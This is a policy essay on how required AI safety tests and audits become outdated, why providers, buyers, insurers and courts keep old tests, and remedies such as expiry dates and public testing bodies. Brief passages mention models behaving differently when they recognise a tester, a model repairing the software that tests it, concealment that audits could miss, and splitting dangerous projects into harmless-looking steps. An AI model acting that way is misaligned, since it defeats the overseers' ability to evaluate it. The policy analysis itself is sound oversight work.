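| Time between reviews | A document on this cycle | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
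|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | Developers' own safety frameworks under the Illinois act | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | The EU's sustainability reporting directive, after its first review | 1,000 times | 35 times |
| 5 years | An ISO standard, at the longest permitted interval | 100,000 times | 380 times |

A tenfold increase from 27 hours gives tasks of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A thousandfold increase gives tasks that would take one person more than 13 years. Nobody could time people on such tasks, so the larger figures in the table are better read as a sign that the present measure will stop working than as forecasts.

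Three-year projections are also sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a 10% longer doubling time would cut the three-year growth factor from 1,024 to about 550, and a 10% shorter one would raise it to about 2,200. The yearly factor would stay between 8 and 13.

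An evaluator can use the same formula to estimate how long a new test will last. If its longest tasks are 16 times as long as those that models now complete in half of their attempts, models will catch up after four doublings, or a little over 14 months. A developer that reviewed such a test every year would probably replace it in time. A standards committee that reviewed it every three years would leave it in force for almost two years after models had caught up.

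This applies most directly to tests of dangerous ability, such as whether a model can carry out a long attack on a computer network. Other safety tests may go out of date more slowly. Being able to write longer programs does not make a model more willing to help a poisoner, and an auditor can use much the same check each year to see whether staff can shut a model down. These tests can fail for other reasons, such as models behaving differently when they recognise a tester, but the time horizon does not measure how fast that happens.

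A tenfold increase in task length also does not always mean the same increase in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Everyday work may also change more slowly than test scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as high as those in OpenAI's own data on work inside the company. It also found that the length of real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

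### How often rule-makers look again

A statute usually has no review cycle. Lawmakers return to it when enough of them want to, and they may then do something other than update it. When the EU amended its AI Act two years after adopting it, one of the main changes was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, reviews each of its standards at least every five years. A committee can then confirm, revise or withdraw the standard, and a revision may take several more years. ISO published its standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, so the committee need not review it until 2028. The delay matters less than it would for a test of AI models, because the standard covers matters such as who in a company is responsible for AI risks.

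A harmonised standard also gains legal effect only after the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. The rules for AI in products will not apply until August 2028, more than five years after the request.

Most current AI laws avoid part of this problem by not naming tests. The Illinois act leaves methods to developers, and notified bodies in the EU can choose how to test a system's data. Anthropic likewise describes its own current methods for assessing risk in its compliance framework for California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. China's standard for generative AI is an exception because it uses a bank of questions and requires a certain refusal rate. If American or European rules come to require an outdated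 test, the requirement will therefore probably be in a technical standard or a contract, which attracts less public attention than a statute.

### Who would want the old test kept

Developers have the most reason to defend tests that make their models look safe. Anthropic dropped Cybench, where a perfect score makes a model look dangerous, but its Opus 5 report still includes tests of whether the model refuses single harmful requests, which Anthropic's models do well on. Anthropic also reports harder tests that involve longer conversations, so this is not a sign of bad faith. But a developer that always passes an easy test has little reason to welcome a rule that replaces it with a harder one.

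Buyers want results they can compare. A hospital choosing between two AI products learns little if one supplier reports results from last year's test and the other from this year's. Its purchasing staff may keep asking for the old test because every supplier has taken it, even if they know a better one exists.

An insurer has to compare a safety test's results with claims to find out whether the test predicts losses, and those claims may arrive years later. If the test changes every quarter, the insurer will never collect enough claims to judge any version, so it may prefer an old test with a known record to a new one. But once claims show that the old test predicts losses poorly, the insurer has a reason to drop it.

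Courts may give developers a reason to keep running outdated tests. If someone sues a developer for carelessness after a model causes harm, the court has to decide what a careful developer would have done, and a test that the whole industry ran is convenient evidence. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to keep running it. But following industry custom is not a complete defence in American law. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tug owners did not supply them. A developer that relied on a test it knew to be useless could also be held liable.

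When tests go out of date quickly, providers have a stronger reason to defend a test that the law requires. The provider in the earlier example earned $4.8 million a year from a required test and had to spend $6 million to offer a new one. With five years to recover that cost, it could break even by keeping every client and raising its price by 25%. If the new test lasts only a year, the provider has to charge 2.25 times the old price (1 + 6/4.8) to break even, again assuming it keeps every client.

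A provider that expected yearly changes would try not to spend $6 million on a single test. It could reuse its software and many of its tasks, as METR did in January, when its new set of tasks overlapped substantially with the old one. It would pay its staff to write tests instead of running one. The incentive to defend an old test should therefore be strongest where a provider expected a rule to last and invested accordingly.

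So far, the evaluators have been open about the limits of their own tests. METR's staff have reported that their best-known measure was nearly saturated and hard to replace. But METR is funded mainly by donations and no law requires its test, so it has little to lose by admitting this.

### Whether tests should change as fast as models

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case against fixed standards. It argues that a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year, because it often has to be written before the systems it will cover exist. Larger models can acquire abilities that nobody predicted, and users and developers can combine an unchanged model with new tools. Until early 2023, for example, people assumed that a model that only produced text could not carry out a multi-stage project. Then programs such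 as AutoGPT did so by calling a model repeatedly, and no earlier audit had tested for the risk.

Advances in other technology can also change how dangerous a model is. A model that can write programs may pose no biological risk until better software for designing organisms becomes available. If the questions in a fixed test leak into a model's training data, the model may pass without having the quality the test was supposed to measure. Manheim and colleagues add that no group has the authority to decide when developers should ignore an obsolete AI standard. They want a permanent board to maintain audit standards.

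Their argument is strongest for tests of what models can do. It applies less to audits of how a company collects data, reports accidents or supervises its staff, which they also recommend. They concede that changing rules can produce conflicting standards.

Frequent changes to tests also make it harder to tell whether models are becoming more dangerous. METR estimates how long it takes for the length of tasks that models can complete to double. When it enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth over a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. METR considered the new set an improvement but thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration may have come from the change in the test.

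Long use can also reveal mistakes in a test. Anthropic discovered only after publishing Cybench results that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. New tests are likely to contain such errors too, especially if a developer has to build them quickly. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was testing it, and acknowledged that a badly behaved model could exploit this.

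A dispute over ARC-AGI-3 involved the same choice between a stable test and an up-to-date one. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI preferred its own software, which kept the reasoning, and argued that any test measures the surrounding software as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it needed one setup without company-specific settings to make fair comparisons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both had a point, since customers will use a model with the best software available, but scores from each company's own setup would not show whose model was better. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize published the model's results on both setups.

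A test that every model passes can still be worth running if it costs little to run. If a new model suddenly failed the simple refusal test, its developer would know something had gone wrong in training. This justifies keeping the test as an alarm, but not a rule that lets developers sell a model as safe because it passed.

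## Ways to keep a required check replaceable

Lawmakers can make a required test easier to replace by changing the rule's wording, who writes, runs and pays for the test, or how much providers must disclose about their lobbying. Researchers have tested few of these remedies, and the best experiment concerns auditors' honesty.

### Rules that state an outcome

A law can require developers to show that their models give little help to people planning an attack, and let auditors decide how to check. Regulatory markets rest on this idea. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that frontier audits keep lasting goals while their methods change. They worry that companies will chase a good score once a measure becomes a target, and that written standards will lag behind AI. They cite the PCAOB's general standard for financial auditors, which states what an audit should achieve and gives only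 general guidance on how to achieve it.

If a rule doesn't name a particular test, the law no longer guarantees customers for any one test, so a provider gains less by lobbying to protect its own. But such a rule allows a test to be replaced without requiring it. Under the generally worded SOC 2 criteria, for example, accountants could still accept a yearly penetration test.

The drawback is that someone has to judge whether each method achieves the goal, and clients may look for an auditor who uses an easy method. Lawmakers may also struggle to state the goal. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement on the key risks of AI or how they might arise.

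### Expiry dates

With an expiry date, delay no longer helps a check's defenders, because the check ends unless someone acts to renew it.

American states have tried a weaker version with occupational licences, which people need for jobs such as cutting hair. In "sunset" reviews, state officials periodically consider whether a licence should continue. The economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state legislature had abolished a licence, according to a summary by the Cato Institute, which favours less regulation. In four of those cases, efforts to restore the licence soon followed. Hawaii's legislative auditor has recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times since the 1980s, but the legislature kept the licences. Thornton and Timmons blame lobbying by licensed professionals and the cost of the reviews.

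Car safety ratings offer a more promising example. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, revises its test procedures every three years. According to its *Application of Star Rating* (2025), a rating lasts through the three-year period in which the car earned it and the two periods after that. If the maker has neither replaced the model nor had it reassessed by then, Euro NCAP treats newly built cars as "unrated", although cars built earlier keep their stars. Nobody has to prove that the old test is useless, because everyone expects a new one. Euro NCAP can do this partly because no law requires its stars, so it can change them without legislators' permission.

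Buyers can still keep an old rating in use. Fleet Auto News warned Australian companies that a policy requiring five-star cars is worthwhile only if it specifies the date of the rating. The Toyota Prado, a popular fleet car, had lost its valid rating by January 2023 because nobody had tested a new model within six years. A hospital that asks only whether an AI product "passed the misuse test", and not when, would make the same mistake.

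Setting an expiry date for a required check also has drawbacks. Each renewal gives providers a reason to lobby, and a deadlocked legislature may let a useful check lapse. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of a lapse by letting the specific test expire while keeping the duty to have the model examined.

### Separating those who write standards from those who sell the work

A standard-setter could let providers give evidence but not vote on the text. This would make it harder for them to write their own methods into a standard or block a replacement.

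The evidence that separating assessors from control of the standard would help is weak. Nothing public shows that audit firms held back changes to the SOC 2 criteria, and forced password changes survived in a payment-card standard that assessors do not control. Separation removes one motive for keeping an old check, but does little about habit or caution.

It may also deprive the committee of people who know the test well. A standard-setter could hire its own experts, but would have to compete with AI companies for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour publicly controlled bodies that can pay more than the government does, such as those that oversee American brokers and the electricity grid.

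Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, call for compulsory AI audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. They hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which the public comes to value audits as the law requires more of them. Each new requirement would also give auditors more income to protect, so the case for keeping them from controlling the standards would get stronger as the plan succeeded.

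### Central payment and the Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on any of these remedies comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). In Gujarat, India, a 1996 court order required factories with high pollution potential to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

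Factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a trial involving 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

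1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

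Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of these readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that a factory met the standard in about 29% of their readings.

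The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more pollution at the factories in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

The factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Those factories also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when it found pollution more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% when pollution was under one and a half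 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they could not measure each one's separate effect. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The trial lasted only two years, and in a longer one the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, much more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300.

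The experiment tested whether auditors reported honestly. It did not test whether they would resist new rules, because they measured the same pollutants throughout and nobody proposed to replace the measurements. The colleges also used the auditors' methods, so they could detect an invented reading but not a measurement that no longer reflected the danger. To find out whether an AI misuse test is outdated, a back-checker would have to use a different method, such as observing what people can do with the model.

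Paying auditors from a central fund gives them less reason to please their clients, but they still have as much reason to defend the required check. Auditors who could count on a steady share of the assignments might defend it harder. The fund could also pay auditors to learn a replacement, which would remove the retooling cost that gave the provider in the earlier example a reason to resist. No experiment has tested this.

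Random assignment would also be harder in frontier AI, where few auditors are qualified and each needs time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they have much to learn about a client.

### Public testing bodies

A government body that runs tests itself does not lose sales when it retires one. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine existing audit systems, most of them American, in *Public vs Private Bodies*. Governments tended to do more of the auditing where risks were serious or uncertain, claims were hard to verify, the information was sensitive and there were few companies to check. Aviation safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants are examples. Private firms did more where there were many products to check and less was at stake, as with radio equipment.

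Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in AI tests that concern critical risks and require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could handle company governance, most security audits and simpler model tests, under public oversight. But the comparison of how governments divide the work doesn't show which arrangement works best.

The main difficulty is staffing. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of people. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart has much less. An understaffed public body can itself keep an old check in use, as NIST did through its backlog of encryption reviews.

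A smaller public body could leave routine testing to private firms and study whether the tests still work. It would still need skilled people and access to models, but it wouldn't have to visit every developer. Without such a body, a useless check may survive simply because no one independent of the firms selling it has examined it.

### Disclosure of lobbying

Governments could require providers to publish what they ask of rule-makers. A legislator who knew that a firm earned half its income from an old test could look more closely at its arguments for keeping the test, though disclosure would not reduce what the firm gains from keeping it.

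Existing disclosures often lack this detail, as the American audit firms' disclosures did in the dispute over rotation, or come late, as DEKRA's did in Germany. A more useful filing would name the check, state what the firm requested and the share of its revenue at stake, and be published before the decision. It would also have to cover the firm's work on standards committees.

Records of who asked for a rule can show whether the request came from the industry itself. Some American states hold "sunrise" reviews before they adopt an occupational licence. The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* (2022) examined 494 such reviews in 15 states between 1985 and 2017. Occupational and professional associations started at least 83% of them, and consumer advocates 4%. At least 67% of the reviews involved a request for a new licence, and the groups rarely asked for milder rules such as registration.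 The Institute for Justice campaigns against licensing, but it took its figures from government reviewers' reports.

None of this shows that disclosure changes lawmakers' votes. Disclosure is a small burden, but it could lead lawmakers to dismiss a sound warning because the firm that gave it had something to lose.

### Audits that lapse, and an overseer of auditors

Brundage and colleagues combine several of these remedies in their January 2026 plan. Its four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), differ in method, cost and readiness:

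| Level | How the auditor works | What it could still miss | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, with some private information | Hidden abilities; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on systems and company practices, repeats some internal tests and interviews staff | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
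| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for several years, with full access to its models and the power to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

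A law could require AAL-2 without naming a test, since the levels mostly concern how much access auditors get and how deeply they examine the company, and the plan lets auditors choose their own measures. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The dates for the top two levels assumed large investments soon after January 2026.

The plan also sets conditions under which audit conclusions lapse. A certificate would specify the model version, its safety settings, how people access it, and which changes would require a new review. Auditors would check things that change slowly, such as company governance, once or twice a year, review major events such as releases and serious incidents, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

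A certificate's conclusion can lapse while the test behind it stays in use. A developer that changes its model may have to buy the same test again, which increases the provider's sales. A lapse would lead to an outdated test being retired only if the certificate also assumed that the test still predicted misuse, and someone independent checked that assumption.

Under the plan, a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors, and the government would have final approval of its standards. The body would accredit auditors and inspect their work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors, refer them for enforcement, or revoke their accreditation.

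To protect this overseer from capture, Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also call for several sources of funding, open rules on conflicts of interest, and a role for several governments in appointing and removing board members.

These safeguards would help, but the PCAOB's history suggests where they might fail. Outsiders could still depend on staff who hope to work for the firms they inspect. A government that disliked the overseer's findings could cut its budget or replace its board, and sharing appointments among several governments would protect the overseer only if the others were willing to resist. The threat to revoke accreditation would also be weak if only three or four firms could do the work. A captured overseer might even keep old tests in place by refusing to accredit laboratories with better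 ones.

Having one body oversee the auditors and another decide whether tests still work might be safer, because a provider that captured one body would not control both. The overseer could also publish how its inspection findings changed between the draft and final versions, which the PCAOB's confidentiality rules prevent. Brundage and colleagues also want outside watchdogs to report on audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. These measures would not rule out capture, but they would make it easier to detect.

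### One law in two versions

Suppose a legislature wants to stop people from using AI models to cause mass harm. It could write a rigid clause:

> Before releasing a model, and every year afterwards, a developer shall have a licensed auditor run the Standard Misuse Test, 2027 edition. The model passes if it refuses at least 970 of the test's 1,000 requests.

Or it could write a replaceable one, which relies on a public testing institute:

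> Before releasing a model, and every year afterwards, a developer shall obtain an accredited auditor's conclusion on whether the model makes it substantially easier to cause mass harm. The auditor shall use a method on the Institute's public list. A method leaves the list after 18 months unless the Institute publishes evidence that the method's results still predict misuse. If the Institute finds that they do not, the method leaves the list 90 days after that finding. Certificates based on a method lapse six months after it leaves the list. If the list is empty, the auditor shall choose a method and publish the reasons.

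Both versions take effect in January 2028, and at first they lead to the same test. A year later, developers start selling agents that carry out long projects, so a user can divide a dangerous project into steps that each look harmless. Models still refuse 99% of the test's openly dangerous requests, so they all pass.

In June 2029 the institute asks volunteers to attempt harmless tasks that require the same skills as an attack. Volunteers using the best-scoring models succeed as often as those using the worst-scoring ones, so the test is now outdated.

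| | Rigid clause | Replaceable clause |
|---|---|---|
| June 2029 | The institute publishes its finding, but the test remains compulsory | The institute publishes its finding, and the 90 days begin |
| September 2029 | Providers ask a legislative committee for more evidence and a longer transition | The test leaves the list, and auditors propose replacements |
| December 2029 | Developers keep passing the test and showing customers their certificates | The institute lists a test in which agents attempt whole projects |
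| March 2030 | The committee has not yet voted | The last certificates based on the old test lapse |

Under the rigid clause, a careful auditor could warn readers about agents but would still have to pass the model. Developers with perfect scores might join the providers in defending the test. Each month of delay would bring the providers more income.

Under the replaceable clause, the old test's providers could still argue that the institute was wrong, but delay would no longer help them. They could also keep their clients by offering the new test. They would still have reason to defend the duty to hire an auditor and to court the institute's staff, so the clause would make some of the lobbying less visible.

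A serious objection is that the institute could also use its power to change the test to weaken it. Suppose it gets a new director in 2031 who is friendly with developers and lists an easier test. Every model passes, and no legislator has to vote. Under the rigid clause, developers would have had to persuade legislators in public to weaken the test, so rigid wording can protect a good test as well as a useless one.

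The legislature could require the institute to run the old and new tests on the same models and publish both sets of results before switching. It could also let outside researchers challenge the decision in court. These safeguards would make it harder to weaken the check unnoticed, but they would also slow down good replacements, and providers could use court challenges to delay a switch.

The other objection is that making checks easy to remove could discourage investment. BSI warned that uncertainty about Europe's rules could discourage testing companies from building capacity. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* adds that demand for independent assurance does not yet reflect its value, and that providers often struggle to get the access they need. A firm already unsure of finding clients may not develop a test that the institute could remove in 90 days.

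The earlier example gives an idea of the cost. A provider spends $6 million on a new test and has to recover the money before the test goes out of use. If the test costs no more to perform than the old one, each client must pay this much extra:

| Life of the test | Extra yearly cost per client, with 200 clients | With six clients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $6,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 years | $10,000 | $333,000 |
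| 18 months | $20,000 | $667,000 |

With 200 clients, replacing the test every 18 months instead of every five years would raise the extra charge from 10% to 33% of the original $60,000 price. With only six frontier developers as clients, the extra charge for an 18-month test would exceed Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. Large developers could afford this charge, but a small testing firm might struggle to raise the initial $6 million.

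Advance notice of changes makes investment safer. In 2023, Euro NCAP set out the standards that cars would have to meet for each star level from 2026. AI developers and testers could not wait three years for a new test of dangerous abilities, but an institute could announce routine changes several months ahead and reserve emergency removal for tests that had clearly failed.

The institute could also pay for new tests and let every accredited auditor use them. Auditors would then have less to lose when a test was retired, and small firms could enter the market more easily. But the institute would have invested its money and reputation in the tests, so someone else should check whether they still work.
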